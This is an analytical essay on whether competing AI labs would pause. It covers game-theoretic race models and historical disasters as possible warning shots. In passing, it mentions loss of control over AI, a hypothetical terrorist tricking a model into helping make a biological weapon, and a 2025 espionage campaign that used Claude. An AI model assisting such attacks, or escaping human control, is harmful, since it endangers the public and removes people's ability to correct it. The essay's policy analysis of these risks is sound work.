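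In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more information surprisingly increases the danger. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to take more risk. When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader sets its safety at its lead over the second team divided by e, so the smaller its lead, the fewer precautions it takes. However, the teams choose only once and cannot use what they know to make a deal. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

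### A game between two labs

A smaller example, with invented numbers, shows how large a danger must be before it changes a lab's choice. Two labs each decide whether to continue or pause. They split a market worth 20 points if they make the same choice, but a lab that continues alone takes all of it. If a disaster happens, each lab loses 100 points. The probability of disaster is r if both labs continue, 0.6r if only one does, and 0.1r if both pause, because their existing systems carry some risk.

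| What happens | A lab's expected payoff | At r = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Both continue | 10 − 100r | 0 |
| Both pause | 10 − 10r | 9 |
| It continues alone | 20 − 60r | 14 |
| It pauses alone | −60r | −6 |

At r = 10%, if its rival pauses, a lab gets 14 by continuing and 9 by pausing. If its rival continues, it gets 0 by continuing and −6 by pausing. Both labs therefore continue and get 0, although each would get 9 if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term Axios uses in its headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

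The level of danger, r, above which a lab should pause depends on what its rival does. If the rival pauses, continuing gains the lab 10 points of market share but adds 50r to its expected loss, so pausing is better when r is above 20%. If the rival continues, continuing prevents the loss of 10 points but adds 40r, so pausing is better when r is above 25%. Each lab therefore continues regardless of its rival's choice when r is below 20%, and pauses regardless when r is above 25%. Between those values, each lab does best by matching its rival, so joint pausing and joint continuing can each last. Joint pausing is better than joint continuing at any r above zero.

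A warning that raised both labs' estimates of the risk of disaster from 5% to 15% would not change what either lab did. To raise its estimate from 10% to 25%, a lab would need evidence three times as likely to appear if disaster lay ahead as if it did not. To reach 25% from 3%, it would need evidence nearly eleven times as likely.

When r is between 20% and 25%, whether a lab does better by pausing depends on how confident it is that its rival will pause too. At r = 21%, it must be at least 76% sure. At r = 24%, it needs to be only 17% sure.

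These thresholds depend heavily on the assumed loss. If each lab lost 1,000 points in a disaster, as it might if its people counted their own lives, the thresholds would fall to 2% and 2.5%. Competition alone is therefore a poor excuse for not slowing down if a lab's leaders think extinction is a serious possibility. To justify continuing, they would also have to believe that pausing unilaterally would remove little of the danger.

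### Firms that can watch each other

Real labs make this choice repeatedly, and each can respond to what the others do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down, pause and resume at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible only when the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that research. The results have the same three zones as the simple game. When the risk is low relative to profits, the firms always race. At intermediate risk, they may either race or keep pace with safety research, and at high risk, racing cannot last.

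In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, hiding capabilities makes restraint harder, because the longer a firm can keep a new model to itself, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, ignorance was safest. The results differ because Armstrong's teams could use information only to decide how much risk to take, whereas the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can respond to a rival's restraint with their own.

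*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, adds the possibility that a rival is a type that never stops. Each firm suspects this of the other, stopping is permanent, and firms learn that a rival has stopped only after a delay. If trust is low enough, both race until disaster strikes. At intermediate trust, they may either stop immediately or race to disaster. If trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

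When firms have an intermediate level of trust in each other, a modest improvement in monitoring can break an agreement, because a firm that can quickly confirm that its rival has stopped is tempted to wait and stop second. A larger improvement would restore the agreement.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, apply similar reasoning to governments. They argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each side would hold back if it were sure the other would. They also argue that the United States would race only if it thought superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, but that the same belief implies a race could bring war between great powers, loss of control over the AI, and damage to liberal democracy. This is persuasive only about governments that rate those dangers highly, since one that put r at 5% would still prefer to race.

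Official statements do not settle which game governments think they are in. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," said the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). His remark indicates that the United States would continue if China did, but leaves open whether it would pause if China paused, which is what distinguishes a trust dilemma from a prisoner's dilemma.

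### How a warning fails between rivals

The models so far assume that everyone agrees on the size of r. In practice, one lab may find evidence of danger that the others have not seen, and the others must decide whether to believe it. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, models two competing labs, each with a private source of warnings. Each lab decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

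The two-lab game shows why a lab might distrust its rival's report of danger. At r = 10%, a lab gains 14 points from its rival's pause if it continues, and 15 if it also pauses. Each lab therefore wants its rival to be frightened, whether or not the danger is real. Suppose a lab that puts r at 10% receives a report that would justify 30% if honest. If the lab thinks there is a 60% chance that the report is worthless exaggeration, it raises its estimate only to 18% and continues.

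In the conference paper's model, a lab that discloses evidence selectively to make a warning sound more severe can undermine trust in everything the labs share. A warning is most credible when the rival is nearly able to verify the evidence itself. But such a rival may also be close in the race, and in *Racing to the Precipice* a close rival makes the leader cut its precautions.

The paper's other main result is a "hysteresis trap", where hysteresis means that a system's state depends on its past as well as on present conditions. Labs that fear losing their place in the race set their risk threshold for acting so high that even compelling warnings do not lead to joint action. The two-lab game has a simple version of this. At r = 23%, two labs that had already paused would stay paused, but two that were already racing would keep racing, so evidence strong enough to sustain a pause may be too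 weak to start one.

A safety warning can lead a rival lab to speed up, even when everyone believes the warning. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a lab that can publish proof of a dangerous capability. Defenders learn what to fix, but a rival also learns that the lab has probably made progress, and may speed up to catch it. The rival does this only if dangerous findings are a strong enough sign that the lab has a lead the rival could still overturn. Labs with the most valuable leads have the most to lose if a rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often.

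Ding gives a recent example. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing". Public records do not show whether the disclosure changed OpenAI's plans. But OpenAI has reported that it began work on the Navier–Stokes problem within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere, so it does respond quickly to news of others' progress.

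Ding proves that voluntary warnings reduce overall risk if a lab's only reward for issuing one is a lower chance of an accident that would also hurt the lab. Such a lab issues a warning only if it expects the resulting fixes to reduce risk more than the faster race increases it. A subsidy for warnings can remove this guarantee, because labs may then publish warnings that do more to provoke rivals than to help defenders.

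These models give a reason to doubt that a serious incident would be enough by itself to slow labs down, as part (d) suggests. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) predicts that a limited disaster would raise estimates of the danger but do little to reduce the pressure to be first, because a lab that loses the race gets almost nothing. On this view, an incident would slow labs down only if it were severe enough to make governments or labs change the payoffs, for example by making developers liable for harm.

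### Would one lab's pause make a difference?

According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a pause by one lab would change who leads the field without creating the broader deliberation needed. A credible slowdown would require several well-resourced labs, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another. Lawfare agreed that one lab's pause would accomplish little, but suggested that a halt by frontier developers might be the responsible course.

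In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander guesses that removing one company would slow the field by less than 10%, and only if the company kept its staff and computing power from competitors and promised not to use them itself. He thinks the staff would more likely move to competitors and the cloud providers would find other customers, so the leading project might speed up. He also argues that the most safety-conscious lab would lose its influence over policy, and that its collapse would teach other companies never to listen to safety warnings. He would prefer a lab to stay in the race, say publicly that it will stop if its competitors do, lobby for a joint slowdown and work out the details in advance.

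This estimate matters because, in the two-lab game, a lab facing a rival that continues should pause only when r exceeds 10% divided by the share of the danger that its own pause removes. With the original numbers, a pause removes 40% of the danger, so the threshold is 25%. If it removed only a tenth, the lab should continue unless disaster were certain. A 10% slowdown need not mean a 10% cut in danger, but two people who agree about how dangerous AI is could still disagree about pausing because they disagree about how much of the danger one lab's pause would remove.

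*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a more generous estimate. In its model, three labs race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses half its computing power to make AI more capable, the race takes 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule that maximised the labs' combined payoff would lengthen the race to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6%. If only one lab followed that rule, its rivals would cut the share of computing power they use for capabilities research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%.

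That is only about 27% of what the common rule achieves, but it still lowers the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points. These figures are illustrative. Gan takes the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and sets the strength of competition at whatever level makes labs race at the assumed speed, so the model cannot show how strong competition really is.

Critics can also argue that the case against pausing alone leaves out some effects of a pause. A lab that gave up billions of dollars by pausing would be hard to accuse of exaggerating the danger for profit, so its pause might persuade rivals and governments who had dismissed its reports. Labs also react to one another's progress, as the Navier–Stokes episode suggests, so if the leader stopped, the others might feel less rushed. But nobody knows how governments or rivals would respond, and the leader could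 give up its position for nothing.

A lab could also pause for only a few weeks, or pause only the most dangerous kind of research, and give up much less than Alexander imagines. But a smaller sacrifice would be weaker evidence of what the lab believes.

### Changing the payoffs

A binding commitment by both labs would change the two-lab game most directly, because neither could then continue alone. At r = 10%, each lab would get 9 points if both paused and nothing if both continued, so both would choose to pause. An unenforced promise would not achieve this, because each lab could still get 14 points by breaking it while the other paused. A fine of more than 6 points for continuing would make pausing the better choice whatever the other lab did.

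Fines work only if inspectors can detect cheating. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) finds that data centres and chips are the only input to AI research with a notable physical footprint, and that the research needs relatively few chips. A small team working on better methods would therefore be harder to find than a giant training run. So the paper also recommends using financial intelligence to trace people who secretly rent chips or hire researchers, and setting up secure channels for whistleblowers.

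Shakeel Hashim, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, separates the rivalry among American companies from the one between America and China. He thinks the American government could settle the domestic rivalry fairly easily by regulating all the companies at once, but that the rivalry with China would need a treaty both countries wanted to sign and a way for each to check the other's compliance. Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down could face legal trouble, since competition law restricts agreements among rivals. Gan suggests that the law could treat an agreement on the pace of research differently from one on prices or output, but does not show that an exemption would be harmless.

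Liability makes a lab count harm to other people. Suppose that, after a disaster, each lab that had continued owed outsiders another 100 points. A lab's risk threshold for pausing would fall from 20% to about 9% if its rival pauses, and from 25% to about 7% if its rival continues. At r = 10%, both labs would therefore pause. But a company cannot pay damages greater than its assets, and nobody could collect them after an extinction. Liability would therefore work best if courts and companies survived the disaster, or if labs had to buy insurance in advance.

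Sharing the prize would have an even stronger effect. If the labs split the 20 points equally regardless of what either did, continuing would add danger but no reward, and both would pause at any r above zero. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* suggests a version of this in which a windfall clause makes the winner give away part of its exceptional profits. In Gan's model, labs that published every research finding immediately would slow to the same pace as under a common rule, because none could get ahead. In practice, labs would publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals could also read what they published.

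More safety research would help less than it seems, because labs would use some of the added safety to go faster. In Gan's model, when every lab's safety research rises from 5% to 25% of its computing power, racing labs increase their capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 54%, but it would fall to 4% if a common rule also limited their speed. The White House accord of September 2026 sets no such limit.

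### Misjudgement or incentive?

All these models assume that labs know their own interests and pursue them consistently. Most treat the labs as identical and leave out staff, investors and governments, any of which could push a lab to speed up or slow down. They also treat beliefs as independent of incentives, but an executive with a fortune at stake may find it easier to believe that the danger is small.

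Experimental evidence suggests that rivalry affects behaviour even when people know the exact risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a race where a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also raised the chance that a player who won or tied would then suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Players facing a maximum of 90% chose the unsafe option about as often as those facing 60%, and their general taste for risk did not predict their choices.

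An opponent's last move was a much better predictor of unsafe choices. In an analysis of 338 participants, an unsafe choice by the opponent raised the odds of an unsafe choice in the next round by more than 80%. Despite the paper's title, the evidence for an effect of falling behind was weaker, with a statistically significant result in only one of the two fullest analyses. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns only after their planned tests had found nothing. In the experiment, the setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster would hurt everyone.

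The labs' leaders describe their own position as a problem of incentives. Fudenberg and Koh report that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, and he said, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. In the two-lab game a joint pause is better at any r above zero, so even a leader who thought the danger was tiny could honestly give the same answers.

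A lab's response to changed circumstances would reveal more about why it does not slow down. Good evidence of danger should slow a lab that has misjudged the danger, while a lab that continues because of its competitors should respond more to a verified promise from them to slow down. *Racing to the Precipice* also predicts that a lab will take more care as its lead grows, so competition would be a weaker excuse for a lab that stayed careless with a long lead.

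Competition can explain why a lab won't delay a product for six months, but it is a poor explanation for leaving out a safeguard that would have taken a few hours to add. More likely, staff did not see the hazard or nobody had the job of dealing with it.

Records from before an incident could help settle such cases. They could also show what a lab expected its rivals to do. The lab may have misjudged this even if it was right about the danger.

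## What past accidents and near misses changed in other fields

If competing labs won't slow down on their own even when they know the danger, something outside the race has to change their situation. Part (d) of the claim is that only an incident can do that. In other industries, some incidents led to new laws within months, while others with far more victims led to very little.

### Why some disasters change policy

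The political scientist John Kingdon described policymaking as three mostly separate streams: the problems competing for officials' attention, the proposals specialists have worked out, and the politics of public mood, interest groups and the balance between parties. Major change becomes possible for a short time when the three meet. Kingdon coined the term "focusing event" in 1984 for a crisis that pushes a problem up the agenda (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021, *During Disaster*). On this theory, a disaster supplies only the problem. If nobody has a workable proposal, or politicians have strong reasons to reject one, the opportunity passes.

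Thomas Birkland, who studies the politics of disasters, made the idea precise enough to test. He defines a potential focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that causes harm or reveals that worse harm is possible. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of the event at almost the same time. Birkland calls it "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much effect an event will have. Birkland (1998) found in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* that interest groups often compete after a disaster, some to broaden the issue and others to contain it.

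The 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill ended a long deadlock in Congress and led to a new law the next year. School shootings also dominate the news, but DeLeo and colleagues note that they seldom change American policy, because each side fills the debate with its own account of the problem.

The economist Anthony Downs predicted in 1972 that public attention would fade whatever the event. His "issue-attention cycle" has five stages: only specialists notice the problem, the public becomes alarmed and enthusiastic about solving it, people realise what they would have to give up to solve it, interest gradually declines, and the problem then gets only occasional attention for a long period. Simonpoli (2023) gives the murder of George Floyd as an example of an event that sets off the alarm. If Downs is right, reformers need to act before people realise what a solution would require them to give up.

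Fading public interest does not always undo what governments did at its peak. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, examined 2,071 occasions between 1933 and 1982 when the American government created, replaced or abolished an agency. In fields where they could compare the periods before and after the busiest decade, such activity was on average 66% higher after it than before. Some of that increase may have had other causes, since reorganisation was common in most fields in the 1970s. But an agency has a budget, and its staff and clients will defend it after the public loses interest.

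Events can also fail to change policy because a small circle of insiders controls how people define a problem and who gets to decide about it. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes this control, which the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones call a "policy monopoly". Policy stays the same for long periods and changes abruptly when the monopoly breaks.

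### Seven shocks compared

The table sets six cases from health, energy and the environment beside Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose launch sped up a race.

| Event | Known beforehand | Harm and visibility | Was a remedy ready? | Main obstacle | Time to action | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik, 1957 | Soviet missile and bomb tests | No harm; radio amateurs everywhere could hear it | Yes, plans to fund science | Reluctance to spend federal money | 11 months | Mostly |
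| Thalidomide, 1961–62 | Nerve damage in adult patients | About 10,000 injured babies, few of them American; shocking photographs | Yes, a stalled bill | Drug companies | 3 months after the main American news story | Yes |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Valves stuck open at similar plants | No measurable deaths; days of national news | No, utilities devised one afterwards | Little, because utilities led the change | 9 months | Yes |
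| Ozone hole, 1985 | A theory from 1974 | Mostly future skin cancers; striking satellite images | Yes, treaty plans and substitute chemicals | Chemical companies, at first | 2 years | Yes |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | A flaw in the control rods | About 30 early deaths and perhaps thousands later; fallout across Europe | Yes, voluntary guidelines | Soviet secrecy | 5 months | Yes |
| American laboratory mishaps, 2014 | Dispute over flu experiments since 2011 | No known illness; brief news coverage | Yes, withholding grants | Some virologists | 4 months | No, lifted in 2017 |
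| COVID-19, 2020 | SARS and Ebola | Millions of deaths; impossible to miss | In part | Rivalry between states | Weeks for relief, 5 years for a treaty | Too early to say |

The harm an event causes is a poor predictor of how much changes afterwards. Three Mile Island changed the nuclear power industry, although researchers could not identify any deaths from it. COVID-19 killed millions, but the rules on dangerous virus research stayed largely the same for several years.

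### An accident that engineers had seen coming

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped, the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. A film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant had opened twelve days before the accident. The harm from radiation was too small to measure, according to AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023), but about 140,000 people left their homes.

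Much the same thing had happened in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. The reactor was running at low power, and its operators found the open valve in time. Joe Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, then suggested warning the company's customers. Devanney's blog post *A Little Background* describes the sarcastic memo Kelly got back, which argued that the operators had done the right thing because everything had turned out fine. A more senior engineer sent a stronger warning in February 1978, but it also had no effect. Here, professionals with real responsibility for safety reacted the same way as the participants in Dillon and Tinsley's experiments on near misses.

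President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny to investigate. Its *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* found that both the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had disregarded earlier warnings that operators needed clearer instructions. Valves of this type had stuck open nine times before at Babcock & Wilcox plants. The report also criticised the NRC for being so preoccupied with licensing that it neglected overall safety. Officials could license a plant without solving a problem if they had labelled the problem "generic", meaning that it affected many plants.

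Electricity companies responded quickly to the Three Mile Island accident of March 1979. In April, eight senior executives formed a committee to direct the industry's response, according to a report from the National Academies. By 31 July, the industry was planning a national institute to monitor reactor operation, as a letter from the NRC (1979) shows. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) opened in December. It sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each member and compares the results, so the managers of a badly run plant have to answer to their peers. The companies had a strong reason to take part, because another accident at any plant could have turned the public and regulators against all of them.

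World Nuclear News, an industry outlet, reports in *Nuclear the example for safety culture* that a typical American reactor produced about 63% of its maximum output in the 1980s and about 91% later, while automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year to none. Stricter federal rules and longer experience presumably contributed to these improvements, along with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every American utility with a nuclear plant still belongs to INPO, but E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* reports that several nuclear start-ups, all founded after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, are reluctant to join.

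INPO gives some reason to hope that AI labs could police one another, but its member utilities were mostly regional monopolies that did not compete for customers. A utility therefore lost little by sharing its safety lessons or delaying a restart, whereas frontier labs would lose much more from similar steps.

### Remedies waiting for a problem

Thalidomide, a sedative first sold in West Germany in 1957, caused severe limb defects in babies whose mothers took it during pregnancy. The United States largely escaped this harm because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, repeatedly refused to approve the drug without better evidence of safety. When the *Washington Post* told her story in July 1962, Americans learned how close the country had come to a similar disaster. Congress passed a major drug law that October.

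The bill already existed, but it had stalled. It came out of Senator Estes Kefauver's investigation of the drug industry, which he had begun in 1959 mainly because of drug prices. The best-known part of the new law required companies to prove that a drug worked. That rule would not have stopped thalidomide, which did work as a sedative, and Kelsey had blocked it under a law from 1938. Other parts fitted the case better, such as a duty to report side effects and an end to automatic approval when officials missed a deadline. The episode fits Kingdon's theory closely, since a focusing event allowed a stalled proposal to pass. It also suggests that lawmakers may respond to an AI incident by passing whichever bill somebody has already drafted, even if it does not address the cause.

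The ozone treaty took longer to prepare. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, were destroying the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers lobbied against regulation for about ten years. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in September 1987 countries agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which has since cut the use of ozone-destroying chemicals by about 98%.

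By 1985 the United Nations Environment Programme had spent years building a framework for negotiation. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, was developing substitutes it could sell, so it now had an interest in shaping a treaty rather than blocking one. Countries adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to cooperate on the problem, in March 1985. That was two months before the scientists published their discovery of the ozone hole, although AI Impacts lists the convention among the discovery's results. A forecast alone had therefore got governments to negotiate, though it took the hole, the substitutes and several determined negotiators to get binding cuts. This is evidence against the word "only" in part (d).

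### Laboratory accidents and a pandemic

In 2011 two research teams announced that they had altered a deadly bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Leading researchers voluntarily paused such work in January 2012 and resumed it a year later. In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories disclosed that staff might have been exposed to live anthrax, that a shipment of mild flu virus had contained the deadly kind, and that old vials of smallpox had been left in a storeroom. Nobody is known to have fallen ill. In October the government paused funding for research that might make flu viruses or two groups of coronaviruses more dangerous. In December 2017 it replaced the pause with case-by-case review.

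No comparable pause followed COVID-19 for years, although one theory was that the virus leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan. Axios' *The two-sided risks of lab-enhanced viruses* (2021) describes the case against tighter rules: some experts thought critics had exaggerated the chance of an escape, and restrictions might prevent research that could protect people from future pandemics. Those arguments were also available in 2014. The main difference is that officials in 2014 knew whose laboratories had made the mistakes, whereas nobody could prove where COVID-19 came from.

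In May 2025 President Trump ordered a halt to federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. His administration blamed the Covid-19 pandemic on a laboratory leak. Its certainty about the cause, which many scientists did not share, may have influenced the decision more than the evidence did.

DeLeo and colleagues checked the pandemic against Birkland's definition and found that it met little beyond the condition about harm. It built up over weeks, it spread everywhere, and health officials knew about it before the public did. It still took over the policy agenda. Congress passed eleven laws on it between March and August 2020, including one worth $2 trillion. Nearly all of them paid for relief, testing or care, and none changed institutions to prevent another pandemic. It is hard to redesign a system while using it to fight an emergency, so there is some reason to expect a similar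 response to an AI disaster that lasted for months.

### When countries act together

A review written for people working on AI governance compared Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19 to examine why some disasters lead to international agreements. It coded each for five conditions: an existing institution able to organise a response, a clear cause, harm that crossed borders, aligned political interests, and a solution ready to use. Three Mile Island did not harm other countries and produced no treaty. Chernobyl and the ozone hole met most of the conditions and produced treaties. COVID-19 hurt every country, but its origin was disputed and governments were at odds.

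Chernobyl is the clearest example of an accident leading quickly to new international rules. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union admitted it only after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected radiation two days later. By late September, countries had adopted two conventions, one requiring them to notify others of a nuclear accident and the other on giving assistance. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already had the lawyers, the technical experts and the trust of both sides in the Cold War, and had issued voluntary guidelines on notification and assistance in the previous two years.

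Countries agreed to the conventions quickly partly because the conventions required little of them. No country had to close or redesign a reactor, and a binding convention on the safety of the plants themselves came only in 1994. Fukushima, which in 2011 received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, led to no new treaty, only a non-binding plan. So an agreement to report serious AI incidents could plausibly follow a disaster within months, but an agreement to limit AI development would be much harder to reach.

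The review concludes that AI lacks most of the five conditions. A failure could come from the model, the company that deployed it or someone who attacked it, and AI has no body like the IAEA. However, four cases cannot show which of five overlapping conditions matter. The author chose well-documented events that people in AI governance often discuss, and calls the result a rough map. The ozone treaty is a partial exception to the condition that causes be clear, because countries signed it on the basis of a strong theory and a good guess, about two weeks before researchers released the aircraft measurements that tied CFCs to the ozone hole.

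### What an effective AI warning would need

Researchers who want to halt the development of superintelligence have proposed a longer list of conditions, which covers domestic as well as international responses. To have an effect, an AI warning shot must be likely to happen early enough to leave time to respond. It must be visceral, sudden and unexpected. People must attribute it to AI, and it must turn them against further AI development rather than make them want more. Somebody must also have a suitable response ready. The researchers think it quite plausible that no event will meet all these conditions in time.

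A long list of conditions tends to make success look improbable. If each of the eight conditions had an independent 70% chance of being met, all eight would be met only 6% of the time. But the historical cases suggest that several of them are helpful, not necessary.

Photographs of children injured by thalidomide and the evacuation around Three Mile Island clearly mattered because they were visceral. Physical damage matters less than disruption to ordinary life. A cyberattack on Ukraine's grid in 2015 cut power to about 230,000 people for a few hours but made little lasting impression abroad. The 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, damaged no equipment but caused petrol queues and panic buying and drew in the White House. Yet the 2014 laboratory mishaps, which had no visible victims, still led to a pause because they alarmed the officials who controlled the grants.

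*Sudden and unexpected.* Thalidomide's effects emerged over many months, and the ozone hole had been growing for years. In each case, some specialists were not surprised. But there was a moment when the public or officials learned something they had not known. Such a moment may be harder to achieve with AI. The essay *Warning shots* argues that big advances now arrive so often that a casual observer notices only steady progress. It adds that different groups fear different harms, from job loss to extinction, and may each be waiting for a different warning.

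*Attributed to the right cause.* The contrast between 2014 and COVID-19 supports this condition. But a perceived connection can be enough, even if it has little basis. AI Impacts includes two British events of the 1990s, an outbreak of mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, which had little to do with genetically modified crops. European opposition to those crops still rose sharply over the next few years, and national bans followed. An AI incident could likewise lead to strict rules on the wrong thing.

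In most of the cases, including thalidomide, Chernobyl and the ozone hole, a response was already available. But this condition is the easiest to find in hindsight, since almost any successful reform resembles some earlier proposal. Three Mile Island is a counterexample, because the utilities designed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the accident. They could do so quickly because they already had the staff, the money and a shared interest.

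### Could a disaster speed up the race?

Sputnik shows that a shock can push a country to speed up. *Warning shots* points out that Americans already knew, at least vaguely, about Soviet bombs and missiles before the launch on 4 October 1957. A senior American admiral called the satellite "a hunk of iron almost anyone could launch", but much of the public feared that the next one might carry nuclear weapons. Within a year Congress had passed a law providing large sums for education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. Here too the remedy had been proposed before the shock, as the science adviser Vannevar Bush had asked for far more research funding over a decade earlier.

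In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that an AI disaster could have the same effect. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, labs could say that the danger was always the wrong people having AI, so labs must hurry to build better AI for defence. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, labs could say that the model was too stupid to notice and needs to be more intelligent. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect any survivable disaster to come from a fairly weak system, because a superintelligent one would leave no chance to recover. People might then fix the weak system's fault and ignore the larger danger.

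Some people already reason this way. When Anthropic disclosed the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude, it argued that the abilities that helped the attackers also made Claude crucial for defence. Lawfare quotes Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, as saying "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that much of the danger comes from a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when states may miscalculate. On that view, faster development could make the world more stable.

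Sputnik is an imperfect comparison because it revealed a rival's strength, and the natural response was to catch up. Three Mile Island and Chernobyl revealed a danger in the technology itself, and neither persuaded many people to build reactors faster. Italy closed its plants after a referendum. In the United States, no company began building a new reactor for decades, although many cancellations predated Three Mile Island. An AI accident inside an American lab would be more like Three Mile Island, and a sudden Chinese lead more like Sputnik. A Chinese cyberattack carried out with AI would reveal both a rival's strength and the technology's danger, so politicians could use it to argue for either speeding up AI development or slowing it down.

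Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, argues that governments respond badly to warnings, and treats the pandemic as a test of how they would respond to one about AI. Few researchers made the most dangerous viruses, there was little money in it, and millions of people had just died. Campaigners still could not get a worldwide ban on making such viruses, so Soares sees little hope of one for AI, which has enormous economic forces behind it.

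Readers replied that the pandemic is only one case. Governments acted forcefully after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They also acted without any disaster when they repaired computers before the year 2000, tracked dangerous asteroids, and paid to secure Soviet nuclear weapons under the Nunn–Lugar programme. One reader had found it easy to influence pandemic policy in Britain. Defenders of Soares answered that controlling AI is harder than any of these, so governments would have to do better than they ever have. The readers seem right that the pandemic is only one case, but none of their examples without a disaster required governments to give up a profitable technology.

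Firm sceptics may not change their minds even after a disaster. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a group who said that incidents killing 100,000 people or costing more than $10 billion would raise their estimate of the risk only from 0.10% to 0.25%. Researchers inside AI companies may be easier to persuade. In 2022 a prediction market set up by one of Soares's readers gave a 7% chance that some prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. The letter that more than a thousand lab employees signed in July 2026 suggests that this estimate was too low.

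Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a minor disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence. They cite the American invasion of Iraq as a precedent. Iraq had little to do with the September 11 attacks, but some officials already wanted to overthrow its government, and the attacks gave them an opening. So the pessimists and their critics agree that the best-prepared group often gets its way after a shock, and that this group could want AI to go slower or faster.

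### Warnings that nobody remembers

Historians favour the disasters that changed something, so a fairer test starts with all disasters and then looks for changes. Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) did this for floods, storms and other natural hazards in 85 countries in *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*. Under a United Nations scheme, governments had rated their own progress on 22 measures, such as early-warning systems, from 1 to 5. The researchers compared the change in each country's ratings between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 with the disasters it suffered in the first period.

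About three-quarters of the countries reported some improvement, but those with more frequent or more severe disasters improved no more than the rest, and if anything slightly less. A researcher who looked only at countries recovering from a disaster could easily have credited the disaster for the improvement. The changes also varied widely between countries. Chile and Japan are both rich and had both suffered unusually severe disasters, but Chile's rating rose by 0.85 points while Japan's hardly changed.

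The governments rated themselves and may have exaggerated, and four years is a short time for reform. Other researchers using the same scheme did find some association between disasters and progress. Floods and storms are also familiar, whereas Chernobyl and thalidomide revealed dangers that most people had not considered, so a new kind of AI disaster might have a larger effect than another flood.

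Near misses are even harder to count. Hardly anyone would know about the stuck valve at Davis-Besse if the accident at Three Mile Island had not led a presidential commission to go through the manufacturer's files. Most near misses never get such an investigation, so nobody knows how many other engineers sent memos like Kelly's and got similar replies.

People can also forget that a warning worked. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars fixing the Y2K computer bug before 2000. Little went wrong on 1 January, and many people now remember the warning as a false alarm.

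## What recorded AI incidents have changed

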